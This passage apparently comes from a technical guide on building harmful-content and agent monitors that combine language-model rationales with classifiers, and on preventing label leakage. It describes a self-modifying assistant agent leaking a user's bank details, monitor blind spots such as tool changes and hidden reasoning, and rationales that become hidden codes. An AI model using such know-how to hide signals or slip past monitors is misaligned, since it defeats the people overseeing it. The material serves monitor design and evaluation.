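Concatenation, which feeds both sets of features to a small network, achieves almost half of ARG's gain over BERT. Without its two extra training tasks, ARG is only 0.002 to 0.003 better than concatenation, so those tasks seem to matter more than the cross-attention, though Hu and colleagues credit much of the remaining gain to the interaction between the texts. Even full ARG correctly classifies only about 33 more of the 1,951 Chinese posts and 10 more of the 1,258 English ones than concatenation does.

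ARG sometimes overruled GPT-3.5, the model that wrote its rationales. In about a fifth of the cases that ARG got right and BERT got wrong, both of GPT-3.5's verdicts were wrong. In one of these cases, the rationale praised the post's "compact writing style". Hu and colleagues found that this phrase often accompanied wrong verdicts in the training data, and they suspect that ARG had learned to treat it as a sign of a wrong verdict. ARG could fail to correct a wrong rationale that contained no such recognisable phrase.

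ARG would need changes before it could monitor AI systems, because an agent's record may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Hu and colleagues cut texts off at 170 tokens, and BERT accepts at most 512. A builder could use an encoder with a longer context, or apply cross-attention only to the passages the rationale quotes.

*FACTGUARD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) revised both the inputs and the weighting. A language model first restates a post's topic and main events, to remove the writing style that forgers can imitate. Cross-attention then compares this restatement with the common-sense rationale, which comes from Hu and colleagues' collection. For the weighting, two branches each predict a weight. Training pushes the first branch's weight towards 0 in every case, and the second's towards the language model's verdict (1 for fake, 0 for real). The idea is that a rationale is more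 informative when the language model has found a contradiction than when it has found nothing wrong. But the first branch's target never varies, so it can't help the network learn which cases to trust.

FactGuard scored 0.801 in Chinese and 0.805 in English. Without the weighting, it scored 0.778 and 0.780, and with ARG's version of the weighting, it scored 0.782 and 0.775. Its lead over ARG in English depends on the encoder, which was RoBERTa for FactGuard and BERT for ARG. With BERT, FactGuard scored 0.784, slightly below ARG's 0.790. In Chinese, replacing BERT with RoBERTa lowered FactGuard's score from 0.801 to 0.764. All these scores come from a single random seed, and changing the encoder changed FactGuard's score by more than the gap between FactGuard and ARG.

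The ablations support giving the classifier the original text. FactGuard scored 0.678 and 0.698 with the common-sense rationale alone, compared with 0.768 and 0.765 with the post alone. The same experiments suggest that ARG's premise still held for models after GPT-3.5, since GPT-4o-mini's own verdicts scored only 0.725 and 0.691. It might well not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

In both ARG and FactGuard, one small network makes the prediction that the training task checks, and another produces the weight that multiplies the features. The learned weight therefore may not reflect how far the system trusts a rationale, and a reviewer shouldn't read 0.8 as "80% reliable".

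### Labels that a person can read

A builder can avoid embeddings by having the writer model label the record with terms from a fixed vocabulary. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABENCH*, built a monitor this way for personal-assistant agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures and tools. In one example, an agent had written itself a rule to include full insurance details in all administrative output. Later, when asked to tell a friend that the user would be late for dinner, it included the user's insurance and bank account numbers.

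The monitor reads the agent's reasoning. The writer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, divides the reasoning into segments and labels them with terms such as "authorization check", "unsupported inference" and "planned inclusion". It also tracks each risk and records whether the agent corrected it, brought it back later or left it active. It doesn't see the agent's actions, the final response or the outcome.

A classifier called ExtraTrees then computes a risk score from these labels and their order. It consists of 300 decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no questions chosen partly at random during training. If the score is high enough, another classifier picks out the risks most likely to have caused harm, and GPT-5.6 Sol rereads the full reasoning to check whether any of them remains in the agent's latest plan. The monitor raises an alarm only if the tree score and the result of this second reading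 both pass their thresholds.

Das and colleagues labelled 480 reasoning records from the model Kimi K2.5 and set aside 40% for testing. In that test set, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs (71%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones (9.7%). With so few safe records, the true rate of wrongly flagged outputs could plausibly be from 5% to 17%. The thresholds are also uncertain, because the researchers set a separate pair for each part of the agent that could change, using about 24 validation records for each pair.

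The trees may also have learned partly to recognise modified agents. The records came from matched pairs of agents, one that had modified itself and one that had not, and the unmodified agents never failed in the tasks that the benchmark selected. Recognising modified agents would help much less in a deployment where every agent modifies itself.

Recall was about 90% when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but 55% when it had changed its tools. A faulty tool can do harm even when the reasoning about when to use it looks harmless, and no encoding of that reasoning will reveal the fault. The method also depends on access to the full reasoning. In Kimi's records, the share of risks left active rose from 27.8% for unmodified agents to 46.6% for modified ones. The share hardly changed in GPT-5.6 Luna's records, which had only summaries of the reasoning. Grok 4.3's reasoning was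 encrypted, so the researchers left that model out.

### Training with rationales and predicting without them

Generating a rationale usually takes much longer than classifying it. Distillation avoids generating rationales at prediction time by training a second model, the student, to imitate the internal features of the full system, the teacher. The rationales influence the student during training, but afterward it takes only the original text as input.

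ARG-D, the distilled version of ARG, reuses ARG's encoder for posts and adds a small network trained to reproduce the combined features ARG computes just before its final decision. It scored 0.771 in Chinese and 0.778 in English, keeping more than half of ARG's gain over BERT and scoring about the same as concatenation with the rationales present. So a large part of the benefit came from a better training signal, as with the highlighted film reviews of 2007, and didn't require a rationale for each new post.

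Hu and colleagues also combined the two versions by running ARG-D on every post and sending the ones it was least confident about to the full ARG. Sending 23% of the posts was enough to match ARG's score of 0.784 in Chinese. At that rate, a service with 100,000 conversations a day would need to run the writer model on 23,000 of them. This saving depends on the student having low confidence in the cases it gets wrong. If it misclassifies a new kind of misuse with high confidence, those conversations never reach the writer model. FactGuard's distilled version scored 0.788 and 0.790, as good as the full ARG or slightly better.

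A single large model can also do both jobs, as Ant Group's SingGuard Team (2026) showed in *SingGuard-NSFA*. The team fine-tuned four Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, to write an analysis of a request to an AI agent, or of the agent's response, and then name the types of risk. They then froze each model and trained a small classifier, called a head, for each type of risk, such as prompt injection or theft of sensitive information. Each head uses the model's embedding of the last token of the text.

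The heads use the model's state before it generates any text, so they don't use a written rationale and are closer to the probes described earlier than to a two-stage monitor. Fine-tuning on written analyses may have made that state more informative, but the published comparisons don't isolate this effect. The team also trained heads on Llama Guard 3, which outputs labels without reasoning, and these heads beat every other outside guard model on all three of the team's benchmarks. This suggests that much of the heads' performance comes from their training data.

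The heads were almost as accurate as the full analysis at deciding whether a text was harmful. With the largest model, F1 on requests was 96.4 with the heads and 97.0 with the analysis. The heads took 45 to 57 milliseconds per text, and the analysis took 3.6 to 7.2 seconds. Writing the analysis helped more with naming the type of risk, where macro-F1 was 91.5 with the analysis and 87.4 with the heads. The gap was larger for the smallest model (88.1 with the analysis and 80.2 with the heads).

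These scores are for synthetic requests produced in much the same way as the training data. On requests adapted from five other public datasets, the largest model's F1 was about 91 with or without the analysis, but flagging every request would have scored 80. The reported precision and recall imply that the model flagged about a third of the harmless requests in these datasets in both modes. False positives are therefore a bigger obstacle than speed to using such a system on ordinary traffic.

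In SingGuard-NSFA's proposed deployment, the heads screen all traffic and the model writes an analysis of flagged cases for human reviewers. The analysis helps reviewers decide what to do about a case, but it doesn't explain why the heads flagged it, because they computed their scores without it. The analysis can also disagree with the scores, and a builder could log these disagreements as an easy way to find cases for people to label.

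### Choosing between them

The table compares the main constructions. The figures for examples are those used in the experiments, not minimum requirements.

| Construction | Labelled examples | Work for each new case | What a reviewer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (Sahoo and colleagues) | 68 to 8,390 | Write a rationale, encode it and add up | The rationale, and the weight on the writer model's score; the embedding weights have no readable meaning |
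| Cross-attention with learned weighting (ARG, FactGuard) | 3,884 to 5,204 | Two language-model outputs, then small encoders | The rationales; the learned weights are unreliable as measures of trust |
| Trees on readable labels (SEABench) | 288, including validation | Label the whole reasoning record, then reread flagged ones | Each label, the passage it refers to, and the risks behind an alarm |
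| Distilled student (ARG-D, FactGuard-D) | As for the teacher | One pass through a small model | A score only |
| Heads on a frozen model (SingGuard-NSFA) | About 935,000 requests and 274,000 responses, all synthetic | One pass through a larger model | A score for each type of risk, and an analysis written afterwards |

The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. SingGuard-NSFA's heads take 57 milliseconds per text, so one high-end processor could handle 100,000 texts in a little over an hour and a half. Writing an analysis takes 7.2 seconds per text, so the same 100,000 texts would take about eight processors a full day. These timings are for one text at a time, and batching would reduce both. SEABench's monitor probably needs the most computation per case, because a frontier model has to label every segment of the reasoning before the trees can compute a score.

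A weighted sum is the sensible starting point for a builder with a few hundred labelled cases. The builder can fit it first on the writer model's score alone, then add the rationale's embedding and finally the conversation's embedding, keeping each addition only if it improves results on new cases. Cross-attention is harder to justify because it added little to concatenation. ARG's extra training tasks need only the writer model's verdicts and the labels that the builder already has, so they would be worth trying on a simpler network first. Distillation makes most sense later, once the full system has proved better than a classifier that uses the conversation alone.

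## Keeping the answer from leaking into the rationales

All of these constructions learn from labelled cases how far to trust a rationale. They can learn this correctly only if the training rationales are wrong about as often as those written in use, and in similar ways. With label leakage, the classifier learns to trust the rationales too much. Ordinary testing may not reveal the problem, because test rationales prepared in the same way have the same leak.

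### How a monitor learns to copy

Suppose a builder has 10,000 labelled conversations, half of them harmful. She wants good rationales, so she puts the correct label in the prompt and asks the writer model to explain it. Every rationale then ends in the correct verdict. The downstream classifier receives both the conversation and the rationale, and it learns to copy the verdict because it is always right. If the test rationales are also written with the label in the prompt, the classifier's accuracy is 100%.

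In deployment, the writer model has no label to work from, and its verdicts are right 85% of the time. The classifier still copies them, so its accuracy falls to 85%. A classifier trained on the conversation alone would have reached 90%, without the builder having to run the writer model on every conversation.

The same writer model could have helped. Suppose the conversation-only classifier is confident in 800 of every 1,000 cases and is right in 97.5% of those and 60% of the other 200, giving 780 + 120 = 900 correct answers. Suppose also that the writer model is 85% accurate on both harmful and harmless cases, and that its errors are unrelated to the classifier's. A classifier trained on rationales written without the label would learn that a verdict multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. This outweighs an opposing prediction with 60% confidence (odds of 1.5) but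 not one with 97.5% confidence (odds of 39). The classifier would therefore use the writer model's verdict only in the 200 uncertain cases, get 170 of them right, and reach 95% accuracy overall.

In the leaky training data, the rationale's verdict always matches the label, so only regularisation keeps the classifier's weight on the verdict finite.

### Four kinds of leakage

The builder in this example used label-conditioned rationales, written by a model that had the correct label in its prompt. Labels can also leak through the writer model's training. If she had fine-tuned it on the same 10,000 conversations, it might have memorised many of them and given correct verdicts on 99%, compared with 85% on new conversations. The downstream classifier would then learn to rely on the verdicts as if they were almost always correct. Even if the builder hasn't fine-tuned the writer model, its pretraining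 data may have included a public benchmark and its labels, which would inflate the test results as well.

Artefacts are features of a rationale that reveal the label because of how the builder prepared the data. For example, the builder might have used one prompt to ask what is wrong with the harmful conversations and another to ask why the rest are acceptable, or generated the two sets of rationales with different models. The classifier could then tell the classes apart by the rationales' opening words or length.

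A rationale's length, or a refusal to write one, can be real evidence rather than an artefact. If a writer model given the same prompt for every conversation refuses to discuss 30% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones, a refusal is evidence of harm that the classifier will also have once deployed. That evidence may weaken if the next version of the model refuses less often. Refusals become an artefact if the builder replaces them in one class but not the other.

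A rationale that only restates the writer model's verdict does not leak the answer, because the verdict comes from the conversation alone. Any improvement in detection will therefore persist in deployment. But the builder may attribute the improvement to the rationale's reasons rather than its verdict, and then pay for longer rationales or encourage human reviewers to rely on them.

| Kind of leakage | Will the information be there in use? | What goes wrong | Main remedy |
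|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale written with the label in view | No | The classifier trusts the verdict too much | Generate every rationale without the label |
| Writer model trained on the same cases, or familiar with the benchmark | No | The writer model seems more accurate than it is | Out-of-fold rationales; new or private test cases |
| Artefacts of data preparation | No | The classifier learns to recognise the preparation | One prompt, model and set of rules for all cases |
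| Restated verdict | Yes | Detection improves, but the reasons get the credit | Compare with the verdict alone |

### Evidence from label-conditioned explanations

Written explanations can reveal a label almost completely. For *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), the best-known dataset of such explanations, crowdworkers explained whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. They saw the correct label before writing. A network that read only the explanations, not the original sentences, predicted the label with 96.83% accuracy, compared with about a third for guessing.

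Camburu and colleagues also tried the two-stage design. They trained one network to write an explanation from the two sentences without the label, then used the classifier trained on human explanations to predict the label from that explanation. Accuracy was 81.6% for one version and 81.7% for another, compared with 84.0% for a network that read the sentences directly. This is the same pattern as in the invented example, but leakage isn't the only cause, because the classifier couldn't see the original sentences and the explanations came from small networks of the period. When the researchers checked 100 explanations from the better version, they rated only 64% correct.

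Some of the leakage in e-SNLI came from the collection rules. Workers had to highlight words before writing, then use at least half of them in the explanation. For contradictions they had to highlight words in both sentences, but for neutral pairs the software allowed highlights only in the second. Many workers also used templates, such as "just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]" for neutral pairs. Camburu and colleagues had workers rewrite the 11% of explanations closest to a template because the templates were uninformative, but the labels remained easy to predict from the explanations. A monitoring team could create the same leakage with a form that requires a policy clause for harmful cases and leaves the field blank for harmless ones.

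*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) estimated that about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI and 85% of those in CoS-E, the dataset that Rajani and colleagues collected, reveal the answer on their own. This probably explains much of the jump to about 90% accuracy that Rajani's team saw with human explanations. Hase and colleagues tried four ways of training models on such explanations, two of which passed generated explanations to the model that predicted the answer. None of the four changed accuracy significantly on either dataset.

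A rationale can leak the answer without stating it. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, studied methods that explain a prediction by selecting the most important parts of an input. They proved that if the method is given the true label, its selection can predict that label better than the whole input does, by leaving out the evidence for other labels. In one of their illustrations, a patient whose hospital note includes "denies chest pain" has a 55% chance of readmission. Without the word "denies", the chance might appear to be 80%.

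A writer model given the label "harmful" can leak it by quoting the request for a passcode and leaving out the sentence in which the user says the phone is his own. The rationale would still leak the label even if every quotation were accurate, the word "harmful" never appeared, and the final verdict were deleted.

The same paper proves that a selection made without the true label can't, on average, be more predictive than the full input. Like the data processing inequality, this limit assumes a perfect predictor, so a real classifier can still gain from a rationale written without the label. The paper also shows that a selection made to support the model's own predicted label can make that label seem more likely than it is in individual cases. A rationale written to justify a prediction can therefore be overconfident even if the writer model never saw the true label.

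Label-conditioned rationales can still be useful in training if the classifier doesn't need them as input later. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLMs Hallucination Usable?*, built a fake-news detector called NRFE in this way. They gave Llama 3 each news item with its label and had it write one argument for the label and one against. Llama 3 also scored the item's credibility from 0 to 100 in light of each argument, and tried again if the score hadn't moved in the required direction. NRFE learned to match each item with the argument for its true label and then classified the item using both texts.

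Choosing the right argument requires knowing the label, so Zhang and colleagues considered it unfair to test NRFE on these pairs. They instead tested a student, NRFE-D, trained to reproduce NRFE's internal features from the news text alone. Its accuracy was 85.7% on PolitiFact and 97.1% on Twitter-16, compared with 82.5% and 92.0% for a fine-tuned BERT. The comparison is fair in that both systems read only the news at test time. It's less clear that the arguments produced the gain, since the ablations removed parts of NRFE's training but never the student's imitation of NRFE. The researchers also split each dataset 80/20 into training and test sets without describing any separation by date or story, so related posts may be in both.

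The correct label also appeared in GuardReasoner's training data and in the teacher prompts that Ferrao and colleagues used in their distillation experiments, but the trained models had to write their own reasoning at test time.

### Rationales that become a code

Fine-tuning the writer model and the downstream classifier together, and rewarding whatever wording makes the final score most accurate, can make the rationales meaningless. Research on image classifiers shows why. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied pairs of networks in which a selector chooses the important parts of an input and a predictor sees only those parts. Training adjusts both networks to make the prediction accurate, and usually penalises the selector for choosing too much.

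The selector can leak the answer through its choice of features. With handwritten digits, for example, it can identify the digit and then reveal one pixel whose position stands for the answer, such as the top left corner for 0 and the next pixel for 1. The predictor learns this code and ignores the pixel's brightness. Jethani and colleagues proved that revealing a single feature in this way is the best solution under the training objective if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the objective penalizes each extra feature.

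This happened with an existing method called L2X. Its predictor classified 96.0% of test digits correctly from a single pixel out of 784. The researchers then gave the same pixels to a separate evaluator, which they had trained on images with random pixels hidden so it couldn't have learned the code. Accuracy fell to 11.4%, about the same as guessing. When they trained the original predictor on random selections too, its accuracy was 93.8%, and the separate evaluator reached 86.7% on the selected pixels. Training a new evaluator on L2X's own selections wouldn't have exposed the problem, because it could have learned the code as well.

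The 96.0% was genuine accuracy on new images, since the selector had no access to the true labels. The code therefore restates a prediction in a hidden form, which would matter most to people reading the explanations. In a similar experiment with chest X-rays, two radiologists ranked four methods by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. The method with separate training had an average rank of 1.08, and the three with joint training averaged between 2.29 and 3.57.

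The proof is about selecting features, and prose offers far more ways to hide a code. A writer model trained jointly with the classifier could begin its rationales for harmful cases with "The user asks" and those for harmless ones with "This user asks", and the training objective would not favour an actual reason over that signal. The simplest precaution is to leave the writer model unchanged while training the classifier. If the builder has already trained them together, she can have another model paraphrase the rationales without seeing the labels, then check how much of the classifier's accuracy remains. Paraphrasing should remove a code that depends on exact wording but mostly preserve an actual reason.

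Omissions can also leak the answer. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a café whose profit depends on hot drinks in cold weather and iced drinks in warm weather. A selector can leave out the temperature on every warm day, so that a missing temperature means "warm". The paper's method keeps joint training but fills gaps with values drawn at random from the rest of the data instead of a fixed zero, which makes a gap hard to recognise. The experiments showed no leakage with this method, even when the features were highly correlated. A rationale with fixed fields could leak the answer in the same way if the writer model left an "innocent explanation" field blank only in harmful cases.

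Concept bottleneck models have a related problem. These models first score an input on named concepts, such as wing colour in a photograph of a bird, and then predict the label from the scores alone. If a score can take any value from 0 to 1, joint training can encode information about the label in small differences between scores, even when that information has nothing to do with the concept. A reviewer would read 0.62 and 0.64 for "user conceals an action" as practically the same answer, but the classifier might use the difference to predict the label. Restricting the answers to yes, no and unclear leaves less room for this, but loses some information about uncertainty.

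### Scores that try to discount the label

Researchers have proposed several scores for how much a rationale contributes beyond giving away the answer. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), from Hase and colleagues, measures how well a rationale helps a second model, the simulator, predict the first model's output ŷ. The simulator makes three predictions for each case: from the input x, from the rationale r, and from both. If it can predict ŷ from r alone, the rationale counts as leaking (k = 1), and otherwise as non-leaking (k = 0). LAS then averages the benefit of adding r within each group, and gives the two groups equal weight:

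$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i, r_i]-\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i]\Big), \qquad \text{LAS}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1\right)$$

Here 𝟙 is 1 if the simulator predicts ŷ correctly from the listed texts and 0 otherwise, and n_k is the number of cases in the group. With one model's explanations on the e-SNLI task, the simulator was right 93.7% of the time, but LAS was −15.8 points because the explanations that didn't leak tended to lower its accuracy. To use LAS for a monitor, a builder would replace ŷ with the true label.

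LAS relies on the simulator to detect leaks, but the simulator misses many. The researchers judged 600 cases themselves and found that 87 of the 214 explanations the simulator had classed as non-leaking did give the answer away. LAS also becomes unstable when nearly every explanation leaks, because it weights leaking and non-leaking explanations equally as groups. If 97% of 10,000 explanations leak, the other 300 count for half the score, and if all of them leak, LAS is undefined. The definition of a leak is also too broad for monitoring. "The user wants to track his former partner without her knowledge" counts as a leak because it predicts the label without the conversation, even though it gives a good reason for that label.

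REV, from Chen and colleagues, measures how much a rationale adds to b, a vacuous rationale for the same input and label:

$$\text{REV}(x,y,r) = \log g[r,b](y)-\log g'[b](y)$$

The model g′ predicts the label from b, and g predicts it from b and r together. A positive score means the rationale makes the label more probable than the vacuous sentence does alone. But b already contains the label. If g′ learns to extract it from b, it will assign the label a probability close to 1, and even an excellent rationale can't raise that much. REV also gives a positive score to an informative argument for a wrong label, so Chen and colleagues recommend it as a supplement to accuracy.

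*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tries to make the evaluating model ignore leaked words. It has three steps:

1. Train a very simple classifier to predict the label from the rationale alone, and mark the words that influence it most. A simple model is likely to rely on giveaways because it can't follow the reasoning.
2. Have a language model rewrite the marked words once for each possible label. This creates versions of every rationale in which those words no longer match the true label.
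3. Train the evaluating model Φ on all the versions, with a penalty if it would need to interpret one version differently from another. It should then rely only on what the versions have in common.

The score compares Φ with a model Θ that sees only the input:

$$\text{RORA} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\Phi(y \mid x, r)-\log p_\Theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Jiang and colleagues compared the scores on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human rationale lists relevant facts, for example that people can ride horses. The first row of the table shows the same comparison as RORA, but without the three protective steps. The rows use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a row.

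| Score | Relevant facts | Facts plus "The answer is True" | Question restated as a claim | "The answer is True" alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain without protection | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

RORA is the only score that ranks both rationales with facts above both empty ones, and it hardly changes when the answer is added to the facts. REV ranked the same kinds of rationale correctly on multiple-choice questions, where the possible answers change each time, but failed on true-or-false questions. That failure is more relevant to monitoring, which also has two fixed labels. RORA also correlated better than REV with human ratings of individual rationales (0.36 compared with 0.05), though its correlation is still modest.

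The RORA paper acknowledges that the method doesn't check whether a rationale is true or consistent. RORA may also mistake real evidence for a leaked label. For example, a simple classifier would probably mark the word "covertly" in a monitor's rationales, although the writer model may have inferred this from the conversation. RORA's results also depend on the strength of the penalty, and very strong penalties push all scores towards zero.

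RORA also can't show whether the writer model had the answer when it wrote the rationale, which is a more serious limitation for a builder. In the StrategyQA experiments, GPT-4 wrote its rationales after receiving each question with its answer, and they scored 0.283, well above the human facts. The rewriting step removes words that reveal the label, but the label may also have determined which facts GPT-4 mentioned. A high score therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 would find the same facts without the answer.

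In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) tested an older family of scores, which measure how consistent a rationale is with the model's predicted label. They required a good score to rank the bare label above every other rationale, to respond to changes in meaning, and to stay stable when the model's accuracy changed. The first requirement follows from the definition, since nothing is more consistent with a label than the label itself. It also means that a high score is little evidence that a rationale gives reasons, and Chan and colleagues conclude that future work should move beyond such scores. RORA, by contrast, is designed to score the bare label near zero. A builder who reads that a rationale scored well therefore needs to know whether the score rewards agreement with the label or information beyond it.

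### Preparing the training rationales

None of these scores can fix rationales that the builder generated incorrectly, so she has to prevent most leakage through how she prepares the data.

The builder should generate every rationale without the label, using the same model, prompt, settings and length limit that the monitor will use. Even if the prompt omits the label, a file path may include the word "harmful", or a record may contain a moderator's later decision. Quality control can also leak the label. If the builder discards rationales with wrong verdicts, or regenerates them until the verdict is right, the remaining ones agree with the label just as if the writer model had seen it. Wang and colleagues kept only rationales with correct verdicts to train a model that writes its own, which is reasonable for that purpose. But a downstream classifier needs the wrong ones too, because without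 them it can't learn when to overrule the writer model. Refusals and malformed outputs should also stay in the data, handled as they will be in use.

If the builder fine-tunes the writer model on labelled cases, she also needs out-of-fold rationales. The idea comes from stacked generalization, which David Wolpert introduced in 1992 as a way to train one model on the outputs of others. With 10,000 training conversations and five folds, it works as follows:

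1. Divide the conversations into five groups of 2,000.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the writer model on four of the groups, and have it write rationales for the fifth. Repeat this until every group has rationales from a copy that never trained on it.
3. Train the downstream classifier on all 10,000 conversations with these rationales.
4. Fine-tune a final writer model on all 10,000 conversations, and use it for the separate test set and for live traffic.

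This takes six rounds of fine-tuning instead of one. The final writer model will probably be slightly more accurate than the copies, because it has 25% more training data, so the classifier may give its rationales slightly too little weight. That error is much smaller than the one caused by training the classifier on memorised verdicts. A builder with plenty of data can avoid the extra rounds by fine-tuning the writer model on one half and training the classifier on the other. Labelled examples in the writer model's prompt also count as training cases, so the builder should keep them out of the classifier's data.

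Folds can't remove what a model learned in pretraining. To check for familiarity with a benchmark, the builder can compare the writer model's accuracy on cases from before and after its training cutoff, although the newer cases may be harder. She can also change a detail so that the correct label reverses. In the phone-tracking conversation, she could make the phone the user's own and remove the former partner. A writer model that still calls the conversation harmful may be remembering the original or reacting to the topic. Private cases that have never been online are the safest for the final test.

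Masking the verdict helps to separate the value of the reasons from that of the verdict. This is easiest if the verdict has its own field. Deleting words from running prose is less reliable, because models could exploit the traces of deleted words in pilot experiments by Jiang and colleagues. If the builder removes "did not" from "the owner did not agree to be tracked", the remaining "agree" shows that something like "did not" is missing, since the grammar would otherwise require "agreed". She could instead have another model rewrite the rationale without its conclusion, provided that this model doesn't see the label and treats all cases alike.

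Even a carefully masked rationale will often reveal the verdict, because good reasons point towards a conclusion. Masking is therefore used to compare how well a classifier does when it sees the conversation with the verdict, with the masked rationale, or with both. If it does as well with the verdict alone as with both, the rationale adds nothing to detection. Shuffling the rationales between cases is a further control, which keeps their general style but breaks their connection to the conversation.

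To look for artefacts, the builder can train a small classifier on everything except the content: length, blank fields, refusals, prompt version and writer model version. If this classifier predicts the label well, she should find out why before training anything larger. She can also borrow the first step of RORA and train a simple classifier on the rationales' words, then list the 50 most influential, which a person can read in a few minutes. Seeing "covertly" on the list would be reassuring, but "policy" might mean that only the harmful cases went through a prompt that mentioned a policy.

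The last precaution is to split the data by time and source instead of at random. In a random split, messages from one scam campaign or variations on one jailbreak can appear in both the training and test sets. The writer model will describe them in nearly the same words, and the classifier can recognise the description without learning anything general. All cases from one user, campaign or template should be in the same set, and the test cases should be later than the training cases.

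Separating examples by source matters most when the source reveals the label. Builders often take harmful examples from benchmarks or red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and harmless ones from ordinary traffic. A writer model may write that a conversation "looks like a test prompt", which would predict harm almost perfectly in such data but wouldn't help detect a real attacker. Each source should supply both harmful and harmless cases, and the test set should include at least one source that the classifier hasn't seen in training.

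## Testing whether the rationale improves detection

Once the builder has kept the labels out of the rationales, she can measure how much the rationales improve detection. If a classifier does better with rationales than with the input alone, the gain may come from the reasons they give, from the writer model's verdict or from the much larger amount of computation.

### Seven comparisons

Distinguishing between these explanations requires comparing seven systems trained and tested on the same cases. The recall figures below are invented and assume that each system's threshold limits false alarms to 1% of harmless cases.

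| What the classifier receives | Invented recall | What the result helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Input only | 70% | Whether there is any gain at all |
| Verdict only | 62% | Whether the writer model could simply decide by itself |
| Input and verdict | 76% | How much comes from a second opinion without reasons |
| Rationale only | 66% | How much useful information the rationale leaves out |
| Input and rationale | 78% | How well the full design works |
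| Input and a rationale from another case with the same verdict | 75% | Whether the reasons have to be about this case |
| Input only, in a stronger classifier with the same computing budget | 79% | Whether the money would do more elsewhere |

A paper on this system would probably report an eight-point gain, from 70% to 78%. But adding just the verdict, as a single number, produces six of those points, so the reasons add only two. The stronger classifier without rationales outperforms the full design.

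The builder has to train a new classifier for each row. If she shuffles the rationales only at test time, a classifier that has learned to rely on them will do badly, which exaggerates their value. She should also shuffle among cases with the same verdict, not the same true label. Shuffling among cases with the same true label would often give hard cases correct rationales from easy ones, and the shuffled rationales could then work better than the real ones.

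For these comparisons, a probability is better than a yes-or-no verdict, because a rationale also conveys confidence through words such as "possibly" and "clearly". The share of ten repeated answers that are "harmful" also works. The builder can then shuffle rationales among cases with similar values.

Detecting a small difference between systems requires a large test set. Suppose that, out of 500 harmful test cases, the full design catches 40 that the input-and-verdict system misses, but misses 30 that the other system catches. The net gain is ten cases, or two percentage points. If the two systems were equally good, chance alone would produce differences with a standard deviation of about √(40 + 30) ≈ 8.4 cases, so a gain of ten is weak evidence that the full design is better.

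### Explanations of persuasive memes

*LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* (Meguellati, Zeghina and colleagues, 2025) reports four of the seven comparisons. The main task was to identify which of 22 persuasion techniques a meme uses, such as name-calling or an appeal to fear. Three writer models from 2024 read each meme's image and text and explained its message in one sentence. The prompt contained no label and did not ask for a verdict. The researchers then trained BART, a small language model, on 7,000 memes to predict the techniques.

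The scores below are hierarchical F1, which gives partial credit for choosing a technique related to the right one, on 1,500 test memes. Rows with explanations are averages over five sets of explanations. A captioning model wrote the image captions, and the language model in each column then cleaned them up.

| What the classifier receives | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
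| Nothing (the writer model decides) | 54.2 | 40.3 | 34.1 |
| Text only | 55.8 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| Explanation only | 56.1 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| Text and explanation | 58.7 | 58.3 | 55.8 |
| Text and caption | 58.0 | 57.3 | 58.9 |
| Text, caption and explanation | 60.2 | 58.4 | 58.7 |

GPT-4o's explanations alone were about as useful as the meme's text alone. The other two models' explanations were much less useful by themselves, though Claude's still helped when BART also had the text.

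Part of the 2.9-point gain from GPT-4o's explanations comes from GPT-4o's access to the image, which the text-only classifier didn't have. CLIP, a model that takes both images and text as input, scored 58.2 without any explanation, half a point less than the text-only classifier scored with GPT-4o's explanations. For a fair test, the input-only classifier needs the same inputs that the explanation-writing model was given.

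The captions allow a somewhat fairer comparison, because they give BART some information about the image. In that comparison, GPT-4o's explanations added about two points, Claude's about one and Llama's nothing. Meguellati and colleagues compared these scores with the 57.1 that BART reached with uncleaned captions, which makes the explanations look more useful than they were.

The headline score of 62.2 is the best of the five GPT-4o results, which averaged 60.2 with a standard deviation of 1.4. The average is a better comparison with GPT-4o's own 54.2. The significance tests also treat each baseline score as exact, although retraining BART would probably change its score too.

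### Refusals and softened wording

Meguellati and colleagues had more trouble with two other datasets, Facebook's Hateful Memes and a collection of toxic Wikipedia comments. When asked to clean up or explain this material, language models often refused or replaced the offensive words with milder ones. The researchers therefore also asked for a list of "triggers", which consisted of exact quotes of offensive phrases and themes such as racism.

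Llama 3.1 wrote the explanations and triggers. CLIP then classified the memes, and DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, classified the comments. The table gives F1 and AUC. AUC is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| What the classifier receives | Toxic comments: F1 | Toxic comments: AUC | Hateful memes: F1 | Hateful memes: AUC |
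|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | 21.3 | 92.1 | 28.0 | 59.2 |
| Input and explanation | 20.8 | 91.5 | 27.3 | 58.9 |
| Input and triggers | 25.3 | 91.8 | 38.0 | 63.0 |
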